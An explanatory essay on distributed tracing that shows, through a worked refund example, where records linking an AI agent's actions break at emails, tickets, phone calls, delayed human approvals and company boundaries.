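# Broken links in the tracing of AI-involved work: human handoffs and company boundaries

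## How a trace links one step of work to the next

Distributed tracing follows one piece of work through all the computer programs that handle it. One click on a web page can set off requests to dozens of programs on different machines. Each program keeps its own log, so an engineer who wants to know why the page failed has to pick out the entries for that click from millions of others. Tracing attaches an identifier to the click. Each program receives the identifier with the request, stores it with its record, and passes it on with any requests it makes. The engineer can then find all the records for that click by searching for the identifier.

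*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) proposed tagging every network operation that results from one task with the same task identifier. The design was meant from the start to work across several companies. Each would keep and control its own records, and the shared identifier would let them cooperate if they wanted to. In trials, the traces led the researchers to six faults they had planted, but the trials stayed within a single organisation's network, so the part of the design meant for several companies went untested.

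Google was by then building its own system. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes more than two years of running it and estimates that nearly every production program at the company supported tracing. This was possible because nearly all of Google's programs communicated through the same few code libraries, so engineers could put the tracing code there (under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java) without changing the applications. Developers had to pass the identifiers on by hand in only 73 applications, out of thousands.

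Outside Google, each maker of tracing tools had its own format for the identifier, and a trace could break wherever work passed from one maker's tool to another's. According to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, a group of cloud providers and tool makers drafted a common format and moved the work to W3C in 2018. The result, W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), first became an official recommendation in February 2020.

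### A refund in nine steps

Tracing works well for a click that sets off a few hundred milliseconds of computing, but office work is different. Suppose Firm A sells furniture and Firm B, a haulage company, delivers it. Firm A handles complaints with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software.

1. A customer's email reports a damaged delivery.
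2. Firm A's agent reads the email and opens a ticket.
3. A clerk sees the ticket and phones the warehouse.
4. The clerk types a two-line summary of the call into the ticket.
5. The agent drafts a refund of 4,800 euros.
6. A supervisor approves the refund 19 hours later.
7. The agent pays.
8. The agent files a claim for the damage with Firm B.
9. Firm B's adjuster settles the claim by email.

Nine steps have eight links between them. Anyone who later asks why 4,800 euros left the account needs most of the eight.

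### Spans and parent links

The basic unit of tracing is the span, the record of one operation. It holds the operation's name, its start and end times, and its attributes, which are labelled values such as the amount of a payment or the number of a ticket. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one piece of work and share an identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page from an open-source project that supplies tracing code, likens spans to structured log entries. A span differs from an ordinary log entry mainly by carrying identifiers for the trace, for itself, and for the span that started it.

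The last of these is the parent link. In step 7 the agent's run is a span. During the run the agent sends a request to Firm A's payment service, and that request is a second span, with the run as its parent. When the payment service handles the request, it produces a third span, whose parent is the request. The spans form a tree, and engineers call the span at the top, which has no parent, the root span.

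The payment service runs on another machine and has no information about the agent's run, so it can record the right parent only if the agent's side sends it the identifiers. These identifiers are called the trace context. Propagation means writing them into an outgoing message and reading them out on arrival, and the carrier is whatever transports them. On the web, the carrier is usually a header, a line of technical information that accompanies a request and that the user never sees, but other carriers are possible. To pass the identifiers to a database, Fonseca and colleagues put them in a comment inside the query. They also listed email among the protocols with room for an extra header.

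### One header, two services

W3C's standard defines a header named `traceparent`. Here is one of the specification's own examples:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The value has 55 characters: four fields in hexadecimal digits, each digit standing for four bits, with three hyphens between them.

| Field | Length | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 digits | `00` | Which edition of the format applies |
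| Trace identifier | 32 digits, 128 bits | `0af7…319c` | The trace to which the request belongs |
| Parent identifier | 16 digits, 64 bits | `b7ad…3331` | The sender's own span |
| Flags | 2 digits, 8 bits | `01` | Whether the sender may have recorded its part |

The program that starts a trace picks a random 128-bit number as its identifier, so no central body has to assign one. Among a trillion traces, the chance that any two share an identifier is about one in 680 trillion. When work crosses company lines, the two firms can therefore use each other's identifiers without first agreeing on a numbering scheme.

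Let the agent's request to the payment service be span `b7ad6b7169203331`. The tracing code on the agent's side writes the header above into the request. On arrival, the code on the payment service's side reads the header and checks that the identifiers are well formed. It then creates a span for its own work, with a fresh identifier, say `00f067aa0ba902b7`. The new span keeps the trace identifier from the header and takes `b7ad6b7169203331` as its parent. If the payment service now has to call the firm's ledger, it sends this:

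`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The trace identifier has stayed the same, but the payment service has replaced the parent identifier with its own span's identifier, so the ledger's span will point to the payment service and not to the agent. Each span identifies only the direct caller, and the full chain appears when someone puts the spans side by side.

Each program sends its spans separately to a store, not in the request header. Other software there groups the spans by trace identifier and places each one under its parent. Fonseca and colleagues chose this separation because a network failure that lost the request would also lose any record travelling with it, just when engineers need that record most.

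When a request arrives with the header missing or malformed, the receiving program, under W3C's rules, generates a new trace identifier and continues without an error. A company may also choose to discard an incoming identifier and begin a new trace, which is called a restart. In each case, the spans after the break form a normal trace with its own root span. A reader can't tell from that root span whether the work began there or the trace is missing an earlier part.

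### Span links and baggage

A parent link suits a call in which one operation starts another and usually waits for it. A span link, which is a recorded reference from one span to another that is not its parent, suits other kinds of work. For example, a program may collect fifty requests and process them in one batch. The batch then has fifty origins, but a span can have only one parent. Or a program may put a job into a queue, and another program may take it up hours later under a new trace. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* lists batches, long-running background jobs and the new trace that follows a restart as uses for span links.

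In the refund example, a span link could connect the supervisor's approval to the agent's draft from the day before without making the draft its parent. But the link still needs a carrier, so somebody has to have kept the draft's identifiers for those 19 hours in a place where the approval software can find them.

Programs can also send key-value data of their own choosing, called baggage, along with the trace context. OpenTelemetry's *Baggage* gives the example of a client number that is known at the start of a request and wanted in the records of every later service. Firm A might put the ticket number in baggage so that the payment service could store the number as an attribute, which would provide a second way to find the payment later. Baggage travels with the identifiers, so it tends to get lost in the same places. It can also end up in outsiders' logs, and OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*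 advises against putting credentials or personal data in it.

### Before, called, because

People who read a trace usually want to know why something happened. One event can precede another, one operation can call another, and one event can be a reason for another. These three relations are easy to confuse.

Precedence has an exact definition, which comes from Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. He considered processes, each a sequence of events, that exchange messages. He wrote a → b for "a happened before b" and defined the arrow as the smallest relation that satisfies these conditions:

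- If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

The definition doesn't use clock time, so two events with no arrow between them in either direction are concurrent, even if one happened earlier by the clock. Lamport explains a → b as meaning that a could have causally affected b, which doesn't establish that it did.

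Lamport also described how a system can get the order of events wrong when people communicate outside it. Someone enters request A on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters request B on a second computer. The computers may well put B before A, because only the phone call connects the two requests and the computers have no record of it. Lamport pointed out that no procedure based only on the system's own events can guarantee the right order.

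Steps 3 and 4 of the refund have this structure. Suppose a warehouse worker looks up the delivery on the warehouse's computer during the call, and the clerk then types the summary on another computer. The summary depends on the look-up, but if the two computers exchanged no messages, their records contain no arrow from the look-up to the summary.

Lamport offered two remedies. The people can carry the missing information themselves: the caller reads the timestamp of request A to the friend, who enters it with request B. Otherwise the computers need real clocks that agree closely enough. If κ is the largest error in the rate of any clock, ε the largest difference between two clocks, and μ a lower bound on the time any influence takes to get from one process to another, the order comes out right as long as

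ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

Since κ is tiny, the clocks must in effect differ by less than the time the fastest message takes. A phone call and some typing take minutes, so clocks that agree to within a few seconds are accurate enough. Timestamps can therefore restore the order of the look-up and the summary. But every other look-up in the warehouse that morning also preceded the summary, so the order alone doesn't show which look-up led to it.

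A parent link records that one operation called another, which comparing their times cannot establish. It also implies an order, because a program must send a request before another can receive it. Sigelman and colleagues used this order to correct for disagreeing clocks. They took the times when the caller sent the request and received the response as limits on the times recorded by the other machine.

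Tracing documentation often describes parent links as causal. They are causal in a narrow sense, because the called operation would not have run at that moment without the call. But the call may explain little about what the operation did, and Sigelman and colleagues gave several examples from Dapper, Google's tracing system. A program may save up several requests and write them to disk together. If more than one of those requests is traced, only one appears responsible for the whole write. A request may also be slow because others were ahead of it in a queue, and its own trace does not include them. Dapper sometimes attributed causality to unrelated events, too. Sigelman and colleagues concluded that Dapper was good at finding which part was slow but not always sufficient for finding out why.

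The gap is wider with an AI agent. A trace of step 5 can show that the agent's program fetched the ticket, sent its text to the language model, and then created a draft for 4,800 euros. If the firm stores the text as an attribute, an investigator can read exactly what the model received, including the customer's complaint, the clerk's two lines and perhaps the refund policy. But the spans record only the run that took place, so they don't show which part of the text led to 4,800 euros rather than 2,000. To find out, the investigator would have to alter the clerk's summary, run the step again and see whether the amount changed. This would probably take many runs, since a model's answers can vary from one to the next.

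One step can also be a reason for another without a software call between them. The supervisor's approval is a reason for the payment whatever software connects the two, and the approval record, which shows what the supervisor saw and allowed, is often kept in a different system from the traces. The phone call in step 3 is a reason for the summary, but the only trace-like record it leaves is the clerk's typing. Readers can infer reasons from the calls a trace records, but that inference is weakest where people do part of the work.

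### What a join needs

Joining two records means connecting them as parts of the same work. Joining them without guesswork requires that both sides kept a record, that an identifier passed intact from one side to the other, and that someone is allowed to read both records. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Records go missing even inside a well-instrumented company, because storing every trace is expensive. The first production version of Dapper kept about one trace in 1,024. If programs choose separately which requests to keep, few traces survive whole. Two programs that each keep one request in 16 at random will both keep only one request in 256. The last field of the `traceparent` header is there partly to prevent this. It lets the first program pass its choice on, although W3C allows later programs to decide otherwise. Sigelman and colleagues argued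 that heavy sampling is acceptable because any notable pattern in a busy service will come up thousands of times. That argument works for an engineer looking for slow code, but not for someone asking about one particular refund, which happened once.

Permission to read the records is a separate problem from sharing an identifier, and the X-Trace design treated it that way. A company would keep its detailed records in its own database and send the person asking only a pointer to them. That person would then have to log in, and the company would decide how much detail to show. So two companies may hold the same identifier for work that passed between them while nobody has the access needed to combine their records.

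In the refund example, Firm A has added tracing code to its agent, its ticket and approval software, and its payment service. It keeps every trace, but has made no special arrangements for people, email or other companies.

| Link | How the work passes | Does ordinary tracing record the link? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | An email arrives from outside | No. The customer's email has no trace context in it |
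| 2 → 3 | The clerk reads a screen and picks up the phone | No |
| 3 → 4 | The clerk remembers the call and types | No |
| 4 → 5 | The agent picks up the new text in the ticket | Only if saving the text triggers the agent directly and the ticket software passes on the trace context |
| 5 → 6 | The draft waits 19 hours for the supervisor | No. The supervisor's click starts a new trace |
| 6 → 7 | The approval releases the payment | Only if the click triggers the agent directly and the approval software passes on the trace context |
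| 7 → 8 | The agent pays and files the claim in one run | Yes, as two operations under the same parent |
| 8 → 9 | Firm B's adjuster reads the claim and writes an email | No |

The single "yes" is for an indirect link. The agent's run called both the payment and the claim, one after the other, so the trace shows them as siblings rather than showing that the payment called the claim. With both conditional links in place, Firm A has three separate traces: one for step 2, one for steps 4 and 5, and one for steps 6 to 8. Without them it has five. Steps 1, 3 and 9 appear in none of its traces.

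## Work passed on by email, ticket and conversation

Firm A's tracing code misses the first three links of the refund, which run through an email, a ticket and a phone call. The email and ticket links are much easier to restore than the phone link. An email already contains identifiers that tracing software could store, and a ticket has a number. A phone call leaves at most an entry in the phone system and any notes somebody writes afterwards.

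### How email threads hold and break

Mail programs can group messages into threads because each message has identifiers in its header. Resnick (2008), in *Internet Message Format*, defines the three fields involved. (Engineers usually call this standard RFC 5322.)

- `Message-ID` identifies one message. The computer that creates it has to guarantee that no other message anywhere has the same one, for example by combining the date and time, a counter and its own domain name.
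- `In-Reply-To` appears in a reply and holds the `Message-ID` of the message that the reply answers.
- `References` also appears in a reply. It holds the answered message's own `References` list, with that message's `Message-ID` added at the end.

Suppose the agent answers the complaint by asking for a photo, and the customer replies with one. The headers then look like this:

| Message | `Message-ID` | `In-Reply-To` | `References` |
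|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complains | `<c1@mail.example>` | none | none |
| Agent asks for a photo | `<a1@firm-a.example>` | `<c1@mail.example>` | `<c1@mail.example>` |
| Customer sends the photo | `<c2@mail.example>` | `<a1@firm-a.example>` | `<c1@mail.example>` `<a1@firm-a.example>` |

A `traceparent` header identifies only the direct caller, but an email's `References` header also lists earlier messages in the thread. If Firm A deletes the agent's question, the customer's second email still points to their first.

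This works only if somebody presses "reply". If a customer writes a new message about the same sofa, it has a new `Message-ID` but neither of the other two fields, even if the subject line is identical. The subject line is for people to read, and under the standard it does not connect messages.

Forwarding usually breaks the thread too. When the clerk forwards the complaint to the warehouse, the complaint becomes text in the body of what Resnick calls "an entirely new message". The standard prescribes `In-Reply-To` and `References` only for replies, so the clerk's mail program determines whether the forwarded copy refers back to the original. If it doesn't, the warehouse's answer can be traced through these fields to the clerk's message but not to the original complaint.

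Some mail programs can also resend a message, which keeps the original `Message-ID` and adds new fields that show who sent the message on. Replies therefore refer to the original message and stay in its thread, but their threading fields don't identify the person who resent it.

Pasting preserves the least information. If the agent copies the customer's complaint into a ticket, the email header is not copied with it, so the ticket has no pointer to the original email.

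Threads can also connect unrelated messages. People who need an address often look for an old email, press "reply" and write about something new. The headers then link the new message to the old one, and nothing in them shows that the link is wrong.

The first link in the refund is easy to repair. The customer's email normally has a `Message-ID`, which the agent can store as an attribute of its span and copy into the ticket. Someone can then find the trace from the email, or the email from the trace. Firm A can do the same with the emails it sends. When a reply comes in, the firm's software looks up the identifiers in `References` and finds the trace in which the agent wrote the earlier message. This requires only that the customer's mail program follow the ordinary rules for replies.

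### What a ticket number identifies

A ticket number can serve as a correlation identifier, a value that several records share so that someone can find them together. If the agent, the approval software and the payment service all store the number 7301, one search finds the related records in all three, no matter how many traces or days the work spanned. But the number only groups the records and doesn't show which led to which.

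A ticket also keeps the same number when its text changes, whereas a revised email gets a new `Message-ID`. If the clerk corrects the summary an hour after the agent has drafted the refund, ticket 7301 will contain text that the agent never received. To find out what the agent did receive, an investigator needs the ticket's edit history or a copy of the text in the agent's trace.

People rearrange tickets as well. Ticket systems differ in what they do with the numbers, but the typical problems look like this:

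| Change | Example | What a search by number finds |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | The customer writes twice, and a clerk merges ticket 7318 into 7301 | The trace that opened 7318 still has the old number, so a search for 7301 misses it unless the investigator also knows of the merger |
| Split | The complaint also mentions a missing invoice, and a clerk moves the refund to a new ticket, 7325 | The complaint is under 7301 and the payment under 7325 |
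| Reopening | The replacement sofa arrives damaged in May, and a clerk reopens 7301 | Two refunds and two approvals appear under one number |
| Copy into a second system | The warehouse has its own ticket system, where 7301 becomes W-88 | The warehouse's records appear only if someone copied the old number across, and later edits may exist in just one of the two systems |

The complicated cases are probably the ones that people merge, split and copy most, so the losses are unlikely to fall evenly.

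Even an undisturbed ticket provides little evidence of the second link, from the ticket to the clerk's phone call. The ticket system may log that the clerk opened ticket 7301 at 10:42. If the clerk had looked at a dozen tickets by 11:00 and then made four phone calls, the log narrows down the tickets that could have prompted each call but doesn't show which one did.

### What remains of a phone call

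When the clerk phones the warehouse, no program adds an identifier to the call or reads one from it. Suppose the call lasts six minutes and the clerk then types: "Warehouse confirms damage before loading. Full refund OK." The agent drafts the refund from those two sentences.

An investigator who reads the ticket later can't tell whom the clerk spoke to, whether the warehouse worker checked a photo or went by memory, or whether the warehouse or the clerk thought a full refund was in order. The ticket would look the same even if the worker had mentioned that only one of four chairs was damaged.

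The investigator needs to know which records belong to the call and what the two people said during it. A firm can arrange for either one without getting the other.

| Arrangement | Does it link the records? | Does it preserve what people said? |
|---|---|---|
| The phone system logs the two numbers, the time and the length of the call | Only by time, which may fit several tickets | No |
| The clerk reads out the ticket number, and the warehouse worker enters it with the look-up | Yes, it links the look-up to the ticket | No |
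| The phone system records the call and files the recording by date | Only by time | Yes |
| The clerk attaches the recording to the ticket | Yes, it links the call to the ticket, but not to the look-up | Yes |

Reading out the ticket number applies the remedy Lamport proposed in 1978, in which people carry the missing information themselves. It takes a few seconds and needs a field in the warehouse's software where the worker can type the number. The look-up, the ticket and the refund then share an identifier, even though no record remains of the six minutes of conversation between them.

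### An agent that works over chat, email and tickets

The software company Red Hat (2026) describes an AI agent that handles IT requests such as replacing an old laptop. Red Hat publishes it as a sample application that other companies can install and adapt. Employees reach the agent through the chat program Slack or by email, and it opens tickets in ServiceNow, a ticket system. An employee can start in Slack, continue by email days later, and go back to Slack without explaining the problem again.

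The software does this with a session, a stored conversation tied to a person rather than a channel. It gives each employee one internal identifier and maps it to that person's Slack account and email address. It puts the session's identifier in the header and body of outgoing emails, and checks incoming emails for that identifier and the standard threading fields.

If a request has no session identifier, the software adds it to the person's active session. This is convenient for users, but the match is a guess. If an employee writes in about a broken screen while a laptop request is open, the message could end up in the laptop session.

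Sessions and traces are separate records. In a later post on tracing, Red Hat explains how the agent's services pass each other a `traceparent` header and shows an example trace from a test set-up. The trace begins when the service that handles incoming requests receives one, and ends 3.75 seconds later. The language model accounts for 3.54 of those seconds. A notification goes out to the user, and a 12-millisecond span named `mcp.tool.open_laptop_refresh_ticket` records the opening of a ticket.

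The agent reaches its language model and tools through a program called Llama Stack. The versions Red Hat used did not pass trace context to the tools, so the developers wrote code to insert the header. Without that header, the ticket's creation would have been recorded in a separate trace.

The trace ends at the ticket and has no span for the employee who typed the request or for a technician who picks the ticket up the next morning. In the code Red Hat published, the tool's span stores what the agent sent to ServiceNow but not what came back, so the trace shows that a ticket was opened but not which one. The response presumably includes the ticket number, so a firm that adopts the code may want to add that number as an attribute.

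Tracing has a similar gap when someone replies to an email. Red Hat describes including session identifiers in outgoing emails but doesn't mention trace context, so an employee's reply the next day would apparently start a new trace. Only the session identifier would then connect the two traces, and it would help an investigator only if the firm also stored it in the spans.

### Writing trace identifiers into tickets and emails

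A firm can also use the ticket to carry trace context. Where no ready-made code exists for this, OpenTelemetry advises developers to choose a place in the message that can hold metadata. Firm A could add a trace context field to its tickets. The agent would fill it in when opening the ticket in step 2. When drafting the refund in step 5, the agent would read the field and add a span link from the new run to the old one.

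The programming is modest, but several things can go wrong:

- A field with room for one value loses the old identifier when the next run writes a new one. Keeping a list avoids this.
- A clerk who creates a ticket by copying an old one may copy the identifier too. The new ticket then points to somebody else's sofa.
- Some ticket systems may have no spare field, which leaves only the text. OpenTelemetry warns that a receiver has to remove such identifiers before processing the data. With an AI agent the warning has practical weight, since otherwise the language model receives 32 meaningless digits along with the complaint. A tidy-minded clerk may also delete them.

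If Firm A adds a `traceparent` line to the header of an outgoing email, the customer's reply will usually not include it, because Resnick's rules for building a reply carry over only the message identifiers. An identifier in the body comes back if the customer's mail program quotes the earlier message, but everyone who receives a forwarded copy also gets it. For replies, storing the `Message-ID` of the outgoing email is simpler and works with any mail program that follows the standard.

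With these changes, Firm A can trace the work from the customer's email to the agent's first run, and then to the run that drafted the refund. The record of what the clerk did between the two runs is still only two typed lines.

### Structured notes and the I-PASS study

Firm A could replace the clerk's empty text box with a form. It might have fields for whom the clerk spoke to, what that person checked, what they established, what remained uncertain, and who decided on a full refund. The best evidence on such structured notes comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change.

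Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine paediatric residency programmes in the United States and Canada. They introduced a standard handoff called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. For the synthesis, the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. Residents used I-PASS both in written documents and in conversation.

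Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and daily surveys of the residents. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. They agreed on 70% of the incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

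| Outcome | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | down 23% |
| Preventable harm to patients, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | down 30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |

The handoffs took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before. All nine elements the researchers looked for in the written documents became more common, as did all five in the conversations.

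Starmer and colleagues think the programme probably caused the improvement, partly because harm that no handoff could have prevented stayed about the same. They don't claim to have proved it, because the study compared each hospital with its own past and had no separate control group. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals but not at the other three, although handoffs improved there too. Besides introducing a form, the programme had residents attend a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors observed them and gave feedback. The researchers can't tell which of these parts mattered.

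The main limitation for Firm A is that the study measured errors and harm to patients, not whether someone could later trace a treatment back to the conversation that led to it. The nine written elements included dated laboratory results and vital signs, which a reader could look up in the patient's record, but no reference to an earlier conversation. A format designed to help the next doctor may leave out what an investigator would need, such as who supplied a fact.

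People also have to keep filling in such notes properly, because a form that clerks abandon after a month leaves no record of later handoffs. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs from before the training to 18 months after it. Eight of nine elements were still notably better at the end, but the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions or in several complications. The lasting improvement in the notes may be the more useful result for reconstructing what happened.

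### Transcripts and what recording does to people

A recording would have preserved the warehouse call itself. AI note-takers, which transcribe and summarise meetings, are already common in offices. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, commissioned by a law firm. Of those surveyed, 33.4% said an AI note-taker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22.4% couldn't say whether anyone had recorded them.

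Transcripts can help people find links as well as content. In interviews reported in *Beyond Training* (2025), office workers who used Microsoft's Copilot praised note-taking and summaries more than any other use. When one participant vaguely remembered somebody mentioning a piece of architecture in a meeting, Copilot found the date of the meeting and the slide deck the architecture came from. A ticket that reads only "as discussed on Tuesday" might become traceable in the same way.

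But a transcript can misidentify speakers. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well software understands a series of meetings, includes a case in which a system gave one participant, Devon Ashby, a different invented name in each of two meetings. The system sorted the voices separately for each meeting and had no list of names to match them to. Both transcripts were corrected using a list of the people in the workspace and a sample of Ashby's voice. Until then, anyone searching for what Ashby had said would have found neither transcript.

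Even an accurate transcript omits what people softened, avoided or deliberately left unsaid, as the trade publication Reworked points out. In the refund example, a long pause before the warehouse worker says "yes, I think so" could be the most informative part of the call.

Recording may also change what people say. The largest body of evidence concerns electronic monitoring of performance, such as software that counts keystrokes or records customer calls. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less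 invasively. The effects could be milder at a firm that keeps transcripts only to reconstruct decisions. But employees would have to believe that the firm wasn't also using the transcripts to measure their performance, which it could do.

There is little evidence on AI note-takers in particular, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. In a survey by the vendor Fellow.ai, *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025), 84% of users said they change how they speak when a note-taker is present. This result is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest, but self-reports are a weak measure of behaviour. Read AI's *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) presents the effect of the company's product more favourably. The figure in the title compares how much women and men speak, relative to their numbers in the meeting, so it can't show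 by itself that the AI caused the difference.

*AutoMeet* (2025), which tested automatic minutes at an automotive engineering company, asked 41 people whether they would agree to be recorded. Most would, with an average answer of 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Twelve mentioned confidential or personal data as a reason against it, and four thought that recording inhibits open discussion. But the question promised that the company would delete the recording after producing the minutes, so people were agreeing only to the minutes being kept. An investigator who later doubted the minutes would have no recording to check them against.

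*I, Robot?* (2025) gives the most detailed description of self-censorship. It is a diary study by an author who communicates through text that a device speaks aloud, and who logged those words for seven months. Within two weeks, the author noticed avoiding certain words and phrases without having decided to. Once, the author switched to an ordinary notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbour, so that no record would exist. One person's diary can't show how common this is, but any firm with recorded phone lines should expect people to move the awkward part of a conversation to an unrecorded channel, leaving a log that doesn't show anything is missing.

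Transcripts also create legal risks. Fortune (2026) reports on note-takers that stay in a video call after some participants have left, record the others gossiping about them, and email the transcript to the whole team. Angelo (2026) quotes an adviser, Arielle Patrick, who says she has often seen clients lose legal privilege, the protection that keeps confidential communication with a lawyer out of court. In these cases, she says, a note-taker had sent notes of a confidential meeting to a group that didn't include a lawyer. Firm A might reasonably decide to record calls between its clerks and its warehouse but not its meetings about a dispute with Firm B.

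### Asking people afterwards

If nobody recorded the call, the investigator can still ask the clerk and the warehouse worker about it. Interviews need no preparation and can provide reasons that an identifier would not. Only the clerk can explain why "full refund" appears in the summary when only one of the four chairs was damaged.

An interview relies on the clerk's memory, and the clerk may have made thirty similar calls that week. By then the clerk also knows that the refund has caused trouble, and so has a motive to remember the warehouse's answer as more definite than it was. People also change jobs, and a worker at another company may have no duty to answer.

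Even incomplete records make an interview more reliable. Suppose the phone system recorded a call from 10:51 to 10:57, and the warehouse's computer recorded three delivery look-ups during it. The investigator can show all three to the clerk and the worker separately and ask which one they talked about. If both pick the same delivery, the link is fairly safe, although the reconstruction should mark it as testimony, separate from links based on a shared identifier. The method takes an hour or two of several people's time, which is reasonable for one disputed payment of 4,800 euros but not for every refund the firm makes in a month.

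## Human approvals and the wait before the action

In step 5 of the refund, the agent drafts a payment of 4,800 euros. A supervisor approves it 19 hours later in step 6, and the agent makes the payment in step 7. All three steps happen in Firm A's software, so the firm can keep the records connected without outside help. The links still tend to break because the process that drafted the payment has usually ended long before the supervisor decides.

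### From the draft to the payment

Suppose the agent drafts the refund at 14:10 on Monday and the supervisor approves it at 09:10 on Tuesday. A process could stay open all night, but a restart would wipe out its work. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's code library for building agents, describes the usual alternative:

1. The agent asks to use a tool, in this case the one that pays refunds, and the library checks whether the tool needs approval.
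2. If it does, the library records a pending approval and pauses the run without calling the tool.
3. Firm A's program turns the state of the run into text and saves it, for example in a database. The process can then end.
4. The supervisor decides, often in another program.
5. A new process loads the saved state, enters the decision and continues from the point where the run stopped.

The saved state has to include the trace context, or the new process will start a new trace with no reference to the old one. OpenAI's *RunState* describes the library's saved state as a snapshot that includes the trace. A firm that writes its own code for step 3 may save only the conversation and the draft, because the payment works without the trace context.

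The supervisor's decision may also arrive through a channel that can't carry trace context. *Auto Mode*, an independent guide to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explains how users can approve an action from a chat program on their phone by replying "yes" and the request's identifier. The workflow company Restate sends the reviewer an identifier and uses it to find the waiting run. A button in an email can work the same way. The identifier is enough to resume the right run, but it connects the decision to the trace only if the firm has stored the identifier with the trace context.

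Retries create further identifiers. In AgentScope, another agent framework, an infrastructure failure can lead to a new attempt at the same task, and a retry under the workflow's own rules can create a new task. A manual rerun creates a new run, with a field that refers to the old one. Without such a field, the records would not link Firm A's approval in the old run to the payment made in the new one.

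Finally, tracing software may stop collecting a trace before the supervisor decides. Programs normally send a span to the store when it ends, so a span that is still open when its process stops may never arrive. The Argo Workflows project warns that, in its workflow engine, spans are incomplete if they start in one controller process and end in another after a restart. The automation tool n8n can rebuild a lost span from trace context saved with the run, according to its *Trace executions with OpenTelemetry*. But if the run had resumed after a wait, the rebuilt span lacks the span link to the part before the wait. In the refund example, the missing link would connect the payment to the draft.

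### How Dapr workflows lost their parent links

Trace context can get lost even between two programs running side by side. Dapr is open-source software that handles communication and long-running workflows for other applications. It runs next to the application in a helper process called a sidecar. OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* (January 2026) describes how Dapr workflows lost their parent links. Dash0's *Deep Diving into Dapr Workflows and OpenTelemetry*, by one of the engineers who worked on the repair, adds technical detail.

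The sidecar decides which step of a workflow comes next, and the application carries it out. When the application starts, it opens one connection to the sidecar, and the sidecar sends every instruction over it. Headers go out only when the connection opens, before the later steps exist, so the sidecar had nowhere to put a `traceparent` for each step.

The trace also broke a second time, inside the application. The application received an instruction on one thread and carried it out on another (threads are sequences of operations that a program can run alongside each other). OpenTelemetry's automatic tracing code for Java largely keeps the trace context separately for each thread, so the context would have been lost there even if the sidecar had delivered it. Any call a step made to another service therefore began a new trace. In the engineers' demonstration, one pizza order produced three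 or four traces.

They made three changes:

- The sidecar writes the `traceparent` value into the body of each instruction, so the message itself becomes the carrier.
- Dapr makes the workflow's span the parent of each step's span, so the identifiers it sends match the tree in the store.
- The Java library reads the value and restores the trace context on the thread that does the work.

The pizza order then appeared as one trace, and application developers didn't have to write any tracing code. Mistral AI's *Workflow observability* also asks customers to put `traceparent` in the request body, but its reason is that other software can rewrite headers on the way.

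When Dash0 published its account, the changes existed only in experimental branches of the code. The engineers hadn't yet tested workflows that last hours or days, so they couldn't say whether the repaired trace would survive a 19-hour wait.

### One long trace or two linked ones

An approval doesn't clearly call for either a parent link or a span link, because the payment has to wait for the supervisor but no process needs to keep running in the meantime. According to *Golden Paths for Async Workflows*, a talk about Dapr, the project's engineers put the whole workflow into one trace mainly because people can read it as a single story.

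Suppose the agent's software computes for 8 seconds on Monday and 2 seconds on Tuesday, and the firm keeps 10% of its traces.

| | One trace for all three steps | Two traces joined by a span link |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 19 hours, including 10 seconds of computing | 8 seconds and 2 seconds. Someone has to calculate the wait from the timestamps |
| Overnight | The root span may not reach the store until Tuesday | The first trace is already complete |
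| Sampling | The store keeps the whole trace in 10% of cases | It keeps both traces in 1% of cases and only one of them in 18% |
| Storage | Monday's and Tuesday's spans may end up in different places | Each trace stays together, but a search within one trace doesn't cover the other |

Keeping a root span open all night causes practical problems. Amazon's AWS offers a tracing add-on for long-running functions that puts everything under one root span and sends that span only when the work finishes. AWS recommends the add-on for short runs or for customers who want a single trace, and warns that some tracing services don't accept spans that have been open for hours. n8n has an option to send an extra zero-length span as soon as a workflow starts, so the workflow is visible during the wait.

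The sampling figures apply when the software samples by trace identifier, as n8n's does, and the second trace gets a new random identifier. A firm could save Monday's sampling decision with the paused run and reuse it on Tuesday.

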